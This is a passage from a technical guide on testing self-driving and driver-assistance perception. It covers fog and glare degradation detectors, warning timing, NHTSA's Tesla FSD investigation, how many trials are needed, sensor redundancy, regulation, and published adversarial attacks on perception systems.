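A warning that comes too late to help counts as a miss, but testers should record late and absent warnings separately because they need different fixes.

Scores for individual frames can make a poor detector look good. A detector that checks ten frames a second checks 36,000 an hour, so if it wrongly reports degradation in 0.1% of clear frames, it raises 36 false alarms an hour when visibility is good.

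Even infrequent false alarms can outnumber genuine warnings if real degradation is rare. Suppose a driver encounters degradation once every 20 hours, and the detector recognises 95% of cases but gives a false alarm every two hours. Over 20 hours, the driver receives 10 false warnings and, on average, 0.95 genuine ones, so 91% of the warnings are false. A driver who learns this may well ignore the next warning. For at least half the warnings to be genuine, the detector can give no more than about one false alarm every 21 hours.

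### How far the car travels before the driver brakes

Suppose a car using driver assistance enters fog at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The software takes 1 second to recognise the fog, the car takes another 0.5 seconds to alert the driver, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to take over.

| Stage | Time | Distance travelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software recognises the fog | 1.0 s | 30 m | 30 m |
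| The car alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m | 45 m |
| The driver takes over | 2.5 s | 75 m | 120 m |

The car has covered 120 metres before braking starts, and needs another 75 to stop at 6 m/s². If a stationary car is 150 metres beyond the edge of the fog, the driver has 30 metres to brake and hits it at about 84 km/h. If the software recognised the fog instantly, the impact speed would fall to 48 km/h. To avoid the collision, the driver would need the alert at the moment the car entered the fog.

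A fog bank is often visible from outside, so a good detector can recognise it in advance. If the software recognises the bank at least 90 metres before the car reaches it, the driver is in control when the car enters the fog. Testers should therefore record the car's distance from the edge of the fog at each stage, as well as the times.

The 2.5 seconds is an assumption, and it is too short for a driver who isn't watching the road. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the driver-monitoring camera doesn't work when something covers it, when the light is poor, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with the car's driver assistance switched on, a claim they had not confirmed.

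Professional test drivers who expect an alert will respond faster than ordinary owners, so a team should measure takeover times with ordinary drivers who have used the system long enough to trust it. The team should examine the slowest times as well as the median. At 108 km/h, a driver who takes 6 seconds to respond travels 105 metres farther than one who takes 2.5 seconds.

### Warnings that come too late or too often

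Detectors often recognise the condition, but too late. Suppose a car drives at 30 m/s into thickening fog, and the distance at which its software can detect a stationary car falls by 25 metres every second, from 300 metres to 50. At this speed the car needs 90 metres to stop, including the distance it travels during a half-second reaction time. After 8.4 seconds, the software can no longer detect a stationary car early enough to stop.

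Recognition, alert and takeover need 4 seconds, so they must start by 4.4 seconds, when the software can still detect a car 190 metres away. If the detector triggers only when that distance has fallen to 100 metres, the driver takes over 3.6 seconds too late. This detector would still pass a test that checks only whether a warning appeared.

But a threshold of 190 metres would also produce warnings in light mist that never gets thicker. The team can avoid some of these by making the threshold depend on speed. For a car entering the same fog at 20 m/s, the threshold is about 110 metres, so mist that limits car detection to 150 metres would trigger a warning at the higher speed but not at the lower one. Requiring signs of degradation in ten consecutive frames would also help, but it would delay the warning by almost a second. As with object detection, the team should measure misses, false alarms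 and warning times all with the same settings.

### When nobody can take over

A driverless car doesn't have to wait for a driver, but it has to choose a safe speed by itself. If it needs 1 second to recognise the fog and half a second to decide what to do, it travels 45 metres before it starts to slow down, compared with 120 metres with a driver. If the software can detect a stationary car only 40 metres ahead, the car has to slow to about 19 m/s (69 km/h) to be able to stop in that distance. Slowing at a gentle 3 m/s², to give following traffic time to react, takes another 89 metres, during which the car is still going too fast to stop within 40 metres.

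In very dense fog, the car has to stop, and if it stops in a live lane, it may be hit from behind. It therefore has to recognise the problem while it can still see well enough to find a place to pull over. A test should record how hard the car brakes and where it stops, as well as whether it hits anything. In the Las Vegas smoke event that led to Zoox's recall, the robotaxi braked hard only after it had entered the fire scene. False alarms cause a different problem, because a driverless car that stops for harmless mist blocks the road.

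Tesla now faces both versions of the problem. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the company began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with cars that have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's guide for emergency crews lists moderate rain, fog and snow among the car's operating conditions, according to an Electrek finding relayed in UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. Testers need "moderate" fog defined as a visibility in metres before they can check whether the car stops when fog exceeds that limit.

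### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The most detailed public case of suspected failures to detect degraded perception concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million cars. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

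On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency's summary closing the first stage, describes a system that either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. So the perception error and the missing warning occurred together, and the driver had to notice both without help.

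Tesla developed its degradation detector when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if the cars had had it at the time. "Affected" could mean only a slightly earlier alert, and even if the update had prevented all three crashes, the other six would still have happened.

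In the summary that opened the second stage, which has the same title, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated detector as well as the original and added six recent incidents for analysis. The agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also suspected that crashes were undercounted, because Tesla had described limits in its data and labelling that kept the company from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged. The nine incidents are evidence that the failure happens, but estimating how often would require the distance driven in such conditions.

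### The July 2026 request as a test matrix

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, is a legal demand for documents, but a team could use two of its 24 requests almost unchanged as a test plan.

In Request 8, NHTSA asks Tesla to report, for each sensor, the maximum distance at which the system detects an object, the maximum distance at which it classifies one, and how accurately it measures relative speed. Tesla has to give each measurement for clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla also has to give the visibility or fog density that applies. If it has no such measurements, it has to explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions, and why.

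Request 7 covers how quickly the system notices. NHTSA asks for four intervals, for each condition and severity in which the system hands control back to the driver:

| From | To | Fog example above |
|---|---|---|
| The obscuring condition comes into view | The system recognises it | 1.0 s |
| The system recognises it | The system decides to stay engaged or disengage | Not specified |
| The system first detects it | The system alerts the driver | 0.5 s |
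| The system alerts the driver | The system disengages | At least 2.5 s, if the driver is to be in control first |

The distances from request 8 determine which conditions the detector has to recognise. Suppose a car can classify a stationary vehicle 150 metres away in clear air but only 80 metres away in a certain fog. At 30 m/s, the car needs 90 metres to stop, so the detector must warn the driver. At 25 m/s, it needs about 65 metres, so no warning is necessary. The intervals from request 7 show whether the warning comes early enough.

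A team that uses the matrix would have to specify the target, since NHTSA doesn't and a lorry is detectable from much farther away than a pedestrian in dark clothes. For safety, the distance by which the system has detected the target in 99 of 100 approaches is also more useful than the maximum distance, which is only the best result. The letter's definition of reduced visibility is worth copying unchanged. It covers only conditions that the car can't clear by itself, so testers should run the wipers, headlamps and exposure control normally and assess what remains.

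NHTSA also wants Tesla to list the conditions that the system can't recognise at all. For two detectors, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it asks for the decision thresholds, the counts of correct and incorrect results, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. It separately asks about changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and about any resulting increase in missed detections.

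In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. As part of its inquiry, NHTSA is also asking what evidence supported these changes. A less insistent alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may take longer to notice a genuine warning. A team could test both versions with ordinary drivers in the same simulated fog. If drivers take over one second later with the silent alert, the car travels another 30 metres at motorway speed.

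### Tesla's answer and what remains open

Tesla's main technical answer concerns glare. According to NHTSA, the company has said publicly, including on an earnings call in April 2025, that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The term presumably means that the network receives the sensor's raw light measurements before they are processed into a picture. This could preserve faint contrast that the processing would discard. It can't restore contrast where sunlight has saturated the pixels, because they all give the same value. It also doesn't help when dust or fog blocks the light before it reaches the camera.

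Testers can easily check the claim by driving towards a soft target in low sun with the old and the new software, and comparing the distance at first detection and the longest gap in detection after that. NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide its tests of the feature, identify the hardware and software versions that have it, and assess whether it would have helped in each crash.

On the same call, Elon Musk compared the car to a human driver, with cameras in place of eyes and artificial neural networks in place of biological ones. He expected both to have "the same strengths and weaknesses", according to the transcript in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). A careful human driver who can't see slows down, and NHTSA is investigating whether FSD recognises that it should do the same, or tells the driver to. Tesla's advertising has gone further than Musk did. NHTSA quotes a company post that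 FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether this is consistent with what the system has shown in testing.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes and on photon counting, but not for those on distances and warning intervals. In October, Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way, and NHTSA had announced no finding of a defect. An engineering analysis could provide the basis for a recall, as Transport Topics notes, but it can also end without one.

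The public may never see the numbers. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology. A later answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Independent testers can still measure the warning times with a track, a soft target, a morning with measured fog or low sun, and a camera pointed at the car's display.

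## Deciding how much testing is enough

How much testing a perception system needs depends on how much the car relies on it, meaning how likely a perception error is to cause harm because no driver, other sensor or safeguard catches it. For example, a pedestrian detector may need far less testing in a car whose driver watches the road and can brake when it misses someone than in a car whose only occupant is a passenger in the back. The more a car relies on perception, the rarer perception errors have to be, and the more trials a team needs to show that they are that rare.

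### What raises reliance on perception

Three safeguards can catch a perception error before it causes a crash: a driver who is watching the road, a sensor of another type, and an independent emergency brake. The fewer of these a vehicle has, the more its safety depends on the main perception system. The brake counts as independent only if it has its own sensor and software, because a brake that uses the main system's camera images will probably miss a pedestrian that the main system misses.

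Perception errors that testing misses do more harm at high speed and around pedestrians or cyclists. A collision that would only dent another car can kill a pedestrian. A wide operating domain adds conditions in which perception can fail, such as snow and unlit country roads.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of trials. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is

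(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If each independent trial has failure probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A team that runs n trials without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. The total rises to about 4.7 million if one failure occurs and 6.3 million if two occur.

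A system that only just meets a target of one failure per million trials has a 5% chance of passing such a test, which requires three million trials without a failure. A system ten times better has a 74% chance. Developers therefore have to aim for a failure rate well below the one they want to demonstrate.

The trials also have to be independent. Three million video frames from 5,000 approaches to a pedestrian count as 5,000 trials at most. The result holds only for the mix of conditions in the test, so three million approaches in sunshine give no bound on the failure rate in fog.

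### From reliance to a number of trials

Take again a risk budget of one collision with a stopped car per 100 million kilometres, for a vehicle that approaches a stopped car every 10 kilometres. Let A be the number of collisions allowed per kilometre, E the number of approaches per kilometre, and u the share of dangerous perception errors that nothing else catches. The team has to show an error rate below A/(Eu), so the number of failure-free trials is

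n = 3Eu/A

In this example, n is 30 million times u. The table applies the formula to three imaginary cars. All the features and percentages are illustrative assumptions.

| | Supervised highway assistant | Multi-sensor robotaxi | Camera-only robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Yes, catches 90% of errors | No | No |
| Main sensors | Cameras | Cameras, LiDAR and radar | Cameras |
| Independent emergency brake | Yes, catches half of the rest | No | No |
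| Top speed | 130 km/h | 70 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Rare | Constant | Constant |
| Operating domain | Motorways in most weather | One city, without snow | One city, without snow |
| Dangerous camera errors that nothing catches | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Failure-free camera trials | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 30 million |

The highway assistant and the multi-sensor robotaxi need the same number of trials, but their 5% figures depend on different evidence. For the assistant, the team has to show how real drivers behave and that the brake works when drivers fail to react. For the robotaxi, the team has to show that the other sensors detect what the cameras miss and that fusion keeps those detections. The table also gives all three cars the same budget. If the robotaxis' budget for hitting pedestrians were ten times stricter, they would need ten times as many trials with pedestrians,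 even before allowing for how often they encounter pedestrians.

A wider operating domain splits the collision budget among more conditions. Suppose low sun and dense smoke each get a tenth of the budget, or one collision per billion kilometres, and nothing else catches the perception errors. A car that meets low sun every 100 kilometres will meet it 10 million times in a billion kilometres, so the team needs 30 million failure-free trials. If the car meets dense smoke every 200,000 kilometres, it will meet it 5,000 times over the same distance, and 15,000 failure-free trials are enough.

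In ordinary driving, either set of trials would take 3 billion kilometres. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 40 kilometres a day, would need about 20 years to cover that distance. A team could conceivably stage, record or simulate 15,000 varied encounters with smoke, but not 30 million encounters with low sun. Deliberate tests therefore save the most driving when the condition is rare, provided that the staged smoke is at least as difficult as real smoke.

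### Demonstrating safety by mileage alone

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves safer than human drivers. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, summarise their answer as hundreds of millions to billions of kilometres. The rule of three shows where such figures come from. At a US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) without a death to show that it does no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Showing a modest improvement over human drivers takes far longer, because it requires distinguishing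 between two similar rates.

Gottschalk and colleagues extended the calculation to perception. They started from the 2019 death rate on German roads, roughly one per 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable case, automated cars must be ten times safer than human drivers, perception errors are allowed to account for half of the remaining risk, and one labelled image every 10 metres is enough. The test set would still need 1.5 trillion images. Even at five minutes per image on the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual economic output. Several of these factors are the team's own guesses, but the test would still be impractical if any one changed tenfold.

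A new software version makes the problem worse, since a strict tester would have to start counting again from zero.

### Testing redundant sensors separately

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a way around this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, which sells camera-based driving systems. They aimed for one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they estimated for human drivers. They calculated that testing this directly would take a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles at 30 mph. Under the rule of three, it would take three billion hours.

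Their solution is to build three perception subsystems on different technologies and have each judge independently whether the situation is dangerous. The car goes by the majority. A dangerous miss then requires at least two subsystems to miss the danger together, and a false alarm requires at least two to report the same phantom. Let p be the highest hourly rate of either error in any one subsystem. If the failures are independent, the combined rate of misses and false alarms is at most

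6p²

For this to stay below one in a billion, p has to be below about 1.3 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that takes about 230,000 failure-free hours. Testers score each of the three subsystems separately, so all three can use the same recordings. A hundred cars recording for eight hours a day would collect that much in about ten months, whereas three billion hours would take them 10,000 years.

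*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) applies the same idea to two subsystems. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, the paper calculates that both will fail together once in 100 million hours. It estimates that a fleet of 100 vehicles could validate each subsystem in a few months. Proving the joint rate for a single subsystem would take 10,000 years of driving two hours a day according to the paper, but the correct figure is about 137,000 years, which makes the case for redundancy look even stronger. Multiplying hourly rates is also cautious in one respect, because it counts two misses 40 minutes apart as a joint failure.

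### Proving that the failures are independent

The saving depends on the subsystems failing independently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for weakly related failures by multiplying 6p² by a factor c, which is how many times more often two subsystems fail together than they would by chance. If c is 10, the team needs only about three times as much data.

But c may be very large. If 5% of each subsystem's failures share a cause with each of the others, as in the common-cause example for cameras and LiDAR, c is about 3,900 at the error rates above. Showing that the combined rate is below one in a billion would then take about 900 million failure-free hours, nearly a third of what the direct test requires. Gottschalk and colleagues reach a similar result for two subsystems. With a correlation of only 0.01 between their failures, the amount of data needed falls by a factor of about 100, compared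 with nearly 29,000 under full independence.

They also measured such correlations in small image-recognition networks. Two networks that had learned handwritten letters from the same images had a correlation of 0.71 between their errors. Training them on separate images lowered it to 0.58, while changing the design of one network made hardly any difference. These are toy problems, and a camera and a radar differ far more than two networks reading the same letters. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that two networks are independent just because different teams built them.

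Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect different sensors to fail independently. Radar works well in bad weather but can make errors around metal objects, which don't affect cameras. In fog, they argue, cameras tend to miss objects while LiDAR tends to detect objects that aren't there, so the two make opposite errors. This is only partly true, because fog can also make both sensors miss the same pedestrian.

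Using data alone to show that two subsystems fail independently takes at least as much testing as the test it replaces. To show that they fail together less than once in a billion hours, a team needs three billion hours in which both ran and never failed together. Gottschalk and colleagues derive essentially the same requirement from the statistics of correlation. A team that uses the redundancy argument therefore has to look for shared causes directly, by degrading all the sensors together and by checking what data and software they share. The resulting engineering argument is backed by tests but can be wrong if the team overlooks a shared cause.

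### How ISO 26262 scales rigour

ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults, matches effort to risk using the same severity, exposure and controllability grades that teams use to rank failure modes. Together, these grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. When all three grades are at least 1, the standard's lookup table gives the same result as adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

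Controllability has rough numerical definitions. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, C2 means at least 90%, and C3 means fewer. These ratings are for a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian, with the highest severity:

| Situation | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, at least 99% of drivers would brake in time | E4 | C1 | ASIL B |
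| City driving, at least 90% would brake in time | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |
| City driving, no driver | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| Dense smoke, no driver | E2 | C3 | ASIL B |

A higher level requires stricter design, testing and review. At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a software decision independently affects the outcome, and it sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) assigns ASIL D to following a safe trajectory, especially when the driver is out of the loop. It adds that such a car must keep operating safely for some time after a component fails. One design it describes has a backup path with its own reduced perception, which would need separate tests.

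The ASIL scheme fits perception errors imperfectly, because a detector can miss a pedestrian even when nothing in the system is faulty. In the table, smoke also gets a lower level because the car rarely meets it. That makes sense for a chip failure, which is unlikely to coincide with smoke, but smoke can itself cause a perception failure. A team can use the ASIL to decide how carefully to build and review the software, but it has to derive the number of perception trials from the failure rate.

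ISO 26262 also lets a team split a demanding requirement between two channels. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, or one at C and one at A. The conditions are strict:

- Each channel must be able to meet the original safety requirement by itself.
- The team must show that the channels are sufficiently independent, by analysing shared causes and ways in which a failure in one could spread to the other.
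- The team must still integrate and test the combined system at the original level, with the original targets for random hardware failures.

A majority vote doesn't easily meet the requirement that each channel be sufficient alone. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system. Its main channel fuses data from all the sensors, while separate channels each compute a safety limit from one sensor. The car switches to a fallback trajectory when it violates two or more of these limits, so a single sensor channel that correctly detects danger can't trigger the fallback. The paper concludes, though perhaps not for this reason, that the individual channels must keep their original integrity level despite the redundancy. So a second sensor can reduce the number of perception trials, but it doesn't relax the rules for building either channel.

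### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. In August 2025, Elon Musk argued on X that radar and LiDAR make a car less safe because the software must choose between them and the cameras when they disagree. The experiments on sensor fusion partly support him. In Tian and colleagues' simulations, a misaligned LiDAR caused violations in 95 of 100 scenarios even though the cameras worked perfectly. A phantom radar obstacle can also make a car brake unnecessarily. A camera-only car also costs less, so a manufacturer can sell more of them and collect more recordings, which matters when a test needs millions of trials.

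However, a contradiction between sensors is also useful. If radar tracks a vehicle that the cameras no longer detect, the car can slow down until their readings match. In a camera-only car, low sun can blind all the forward cameras at once, and they may all show an empty road. The harm Musk describes also depends on the fusion software, and testers can measure it by counting the pedestrians that fusion loses and those it recovers. If fusion loses more than it recovers, the extra sensor does make that car less safe, but a better fusion method might reverse the result.

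Mobileye's position is closer to Tesla's than it appears from the public argument. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made cameras the main sensors, for their resolution and low price, and added radar and LiDAR mainly to reach the accuracy required for safety. The companies disagree over whether cameras alone can reach that accuracy. Developers of a camera-only driverless car have to demonstrate its entire error rate on one kind of sensor, with no allowance for redundancy from other kinds. Tesla has a large enough fleet to attempt this, but it has not published the failure rates for each condition that outsiders would need to check the result.

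The best evidence might be in Tesla's files. In its investigation of crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA asked about "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted earlier, which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. NHTSA hasn't published the document's contents, and the title doesn't show what it concludes. The agency also asked for validation work in poor visibility from before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone. If both sets include the same scenarios, comparing them would show how much detection improved or worsened without radar.

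A supervising driver who sees the danger can make up for some of the camera's errors. That argument isn't available for Tesla's driverless Cybercab.

### What regulators require at each level

The main rule for driver assistance in Europe is UN Regulation No. 171. According to Tesla Mag, it requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement, including gaze and head position, and to give increasingly insistent visual, audible and haptic alerts when the driver stops paying attention. The regulation thus treats an attentive driver as a safeguard.

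On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving after about 18 months of tests on tracks and roads. Tesla Mag gives UN Regulation 171 as the legal basis, while UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* names Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, an exemption for new technology that existing rules don't cover. Probably both apply, with the exemption covering functions that go beyond the UN regulation. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Sighs At EU-Wide FSD Approval Delay*, a national authority has to show a comparable level of safety to grant such a permit.

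The Netherlands then asked the EU to extend the approval to all member states. Extension needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The responsible committee discussed the request in June and October without voting, and later moved a vote planned for 1 December to 15 December. By late November, twelve countries had approved the system nationally, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reported that Germany backed fast EU-wide approval in October. On 4 December, the French transport minister said France would vote in favour, according to *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026). If the twelve countries also vote in favour, they, Germany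 and France would provide 14 votes, one short of the minimum. A rejection would also invalidate the national approvals.

The public dispute has mostly been about speeding, driver monitoring and the product's name. Under pressure from several governments, Tesla tightened driver monitoring, renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and lowered the maximum a driver can set it above the speed limit from 50% to 10%. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission confirmed further safety-related changes as a condition of EU approval. There has been little public discussion of how well the cameras detect a pedestrian in fog, and the approval file is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the RDW tested this.

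Early fleet data can establish little about safety. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports a Dutch statement from June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven around 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". By the rule of three, this puts the rate of relevant incidents, however defined, below about one per 8 million kilometres. The figure gives no useful bound on deaths, because Germany's average rate would predict only about 0.1 deaths over that distance. It also covers the software and a supervising driver together, so it doesn't show how often the software alone would have crashed.

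European rules require more as the driver's role shrinks. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, forbids an active system from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable by the standard of a competent and careful human driver. For driverless systems, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum planned to vote on a new regulation in June 2026. The draft requires a safety case, an audited safety management system, tests, and monitoring of cars in service.

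In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall afterwards. TechCentral.ie notes that nobody there approves driver-assistance software in advance, whereas in Europe an authority tests each update and can refuse it. Some states add their own conditions, such as California, which requires permits for driverless cars. But federal law doesn't require a camera-only robotaxi to pass more perception tests than a supervised driver-assistance system.

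China has been moving towards the European approach. In September 2025, its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, planned to take effect in 2027. The draft combines driver monitoring with tests on tracks and public roads. Tesla began releasing its system to some cars in China on 4 December 2026, according to Claims Journal.

None of these rules appears to set a number of perception trials or a maximum miss rate in fog or glare. A manufacturer can comply and still test too little for how heavily its design relies on perception, so the team remains responsible for calculating how much testing is enough.

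### Whether a driver justifies lighter testing

Manufacturers can reasonably argue that a supervised car needs fewer perception trials because its driver will catch many of the errors. In the formula above, a driver who catches 90% of errors cuts the number of trials to a tenth. The argument fails if drivers stop watching, and some seem to. According to Tesla Mag, NBC News counted 43 videos of Tesla drivers who seemed to be asleep with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving switched on. Seventeen of the videos appeared in 2026. They can't show how common this is, since nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed, but they show that driver monitoring can fail.

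Some designs may encourage the problem. Tesla Mag also reports that when Tesla's cars detect signs of drowsiness, they display a message suggesting that the driver stay focused with Full Self-Driving. US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi objected that this invites a drowsy person to use a system that requires constant supervision. In the crashes under investigation, NHTSA suspects that drivers may not have known that the car had reached its limits or that they had to intervene.

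Better software can make drivers worse at supervising it. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 kilometres and its alert driver fails to catch 1% of them, which gives one crash per 100,000 kilometres. Engineers then make errors a hundred times rarer, but the driver now goes years without seeing one and fails to catch half. The car crashes once per 200,000 kilometres, so a hundredfold improvement in perception has only halved the crash rate.

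The driver's errors are also not independent of the cameras' errors, because low sun and fog impair human eyes as well. Drivers are therefore likely to miss more of the cameras' errors in the conditions that cause them, and a catch rate measured in clear weather will overstate the driver's contribution. A failure to brake is hard to notice in any weather, because the car carries on as before until it is too close to the obstacle.

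Measuring this contribution takes far fewer trials than measuring a rare perception failure. By the rule of three, if all 30 drivers in a study respond in time, the team can be 95% confident that at least 90% of drivers would do so. With 300 drivers, the figure rises to 99%. As in tests of takeover times, the drivers have to be ordinary owners, and the test has to stage an unexpected error in simulated fog or glare. A team that skips this study should plan its perception trials as if nobody were at the wheel. If the study finds that only half of the drivers respond in time, the highway assistant in the table needs 7.5 million trials instead of 1.5 million.

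## Turning research demonstrations into tests

Researchers regularly publish new ways to make a perception system fail, such as a printed pattern or a flashing light. A team can't turn every research demonstration into a test, because track time is scarce and many of the published failures would never affect its own car. Ignoring them all would also be a mistake, since ordinary objects can trigger some of the same weaknesses. Before deciding which ones to test, the team has to work out whether a demonstration shows that a car would have driven differently, because often it shows only that one component failed.

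### When a fooled detector doesn't change the driving

Most published studies attack one component, such as an image detector, and count the frames in which it fails. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested whether such failures make a car run a stop sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues printed altered stop signs from earlier studies, filmed them from the driving lane at distances between 45 and 4 metres, and measured how often each detector missed them. In a simulator, they then dropped stop-sign detections at those rates while a complete driving system, with a tracker, planner and controller, approached the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The most effective alteration had a 71% success rate against its detector, but the car never ran the sign.

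The table gives the detection rates behind the 71%, for a detector called YOLOv2.

| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 100% | 58% |
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 90% |
| 10 to 15 m | 71% | 76% |
| 15 to 20 m | 31% | 35% |
| 20 to 45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71% success rate is an average over nine ranges of distance. In the five ranges beyond 20 metres, the detector missed even the unaltered sign, and the average includes all of those misses as successes for the attack. The miss rate for the unaltered sign, calculated the same way, is 66%. The alteration therefore added only about 5 percentage points, all within 10 metres of the sign, but a car at 30 mph has to start braking about 15 metres away. To interpret an attack's success rate, testers also need the detector's miss rate for the same scene with nothing altered.

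Such attacks can still be dangerous. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the sign alterations for the distances at which the car decides whether to brake, the car drove through the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. An earlier attack on pedestrian detection, a T-shirt with a printed pattern, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs without any redesign and in 82% after they redesigned it. The simulation may understate the danger, because it dropped detections at random in each frame, whereas a pattern that stays on a sign or shirt probably causes misses over more consecutive frames.

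In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving systems from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in the CARLA simulator. They placed printed patches in the simulated street, some to make the car stop and others to make it steer wrongly. The stopping patches worked on all three systems. The steering patches misled the neural networks they targeted, but the cars stayed on course.

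Two of the systems, TCP and NEAT, had safeguards that overruled the network. These were the controller that turns a planned path into steering commands and a set of rules that compares the path with the GPS route. When the researchers switched off the rules in TCP, the patch made the car leave its lane. In NEAT, the attack failed even without the rules, probably because of the controller. A team that relies on such rules has to repeat the test whenever it changes them, even if the perception software stays the same.

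The experiment covered two locations in one simulated town. The systems tested used only camera images for perception, and as far as the researchers knew, no deployed car uses them. The researchers also switched off realistic lighting on the patches, which probably helped the attacks.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and also concluded that an attack that succeeds against one component does not necessarily cause harm on the road. A false object usually makes a car brake hard only if it persists over enough frames for the tracker to accept it, survives sensor fusion, and appears close enough to require a response. The Munich road tests found a similar gap between recordings and driving for artificial weather. The size of the gap depends on how much processing takes place between the sensor and the steering. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in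 *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, projected false lane markings in front of small model cars that had a single camera and no sensor fusion, and the markings strongly disturbed the steering.

### Results from production cars and newer LiDAR

Attacks demonstrated on research software may not work on production cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS 2025) tested published attacks on the traffic-sign recognition of production cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but they rarely transferred to other cars, so the overall success rate was much lower than the original studies suggested.

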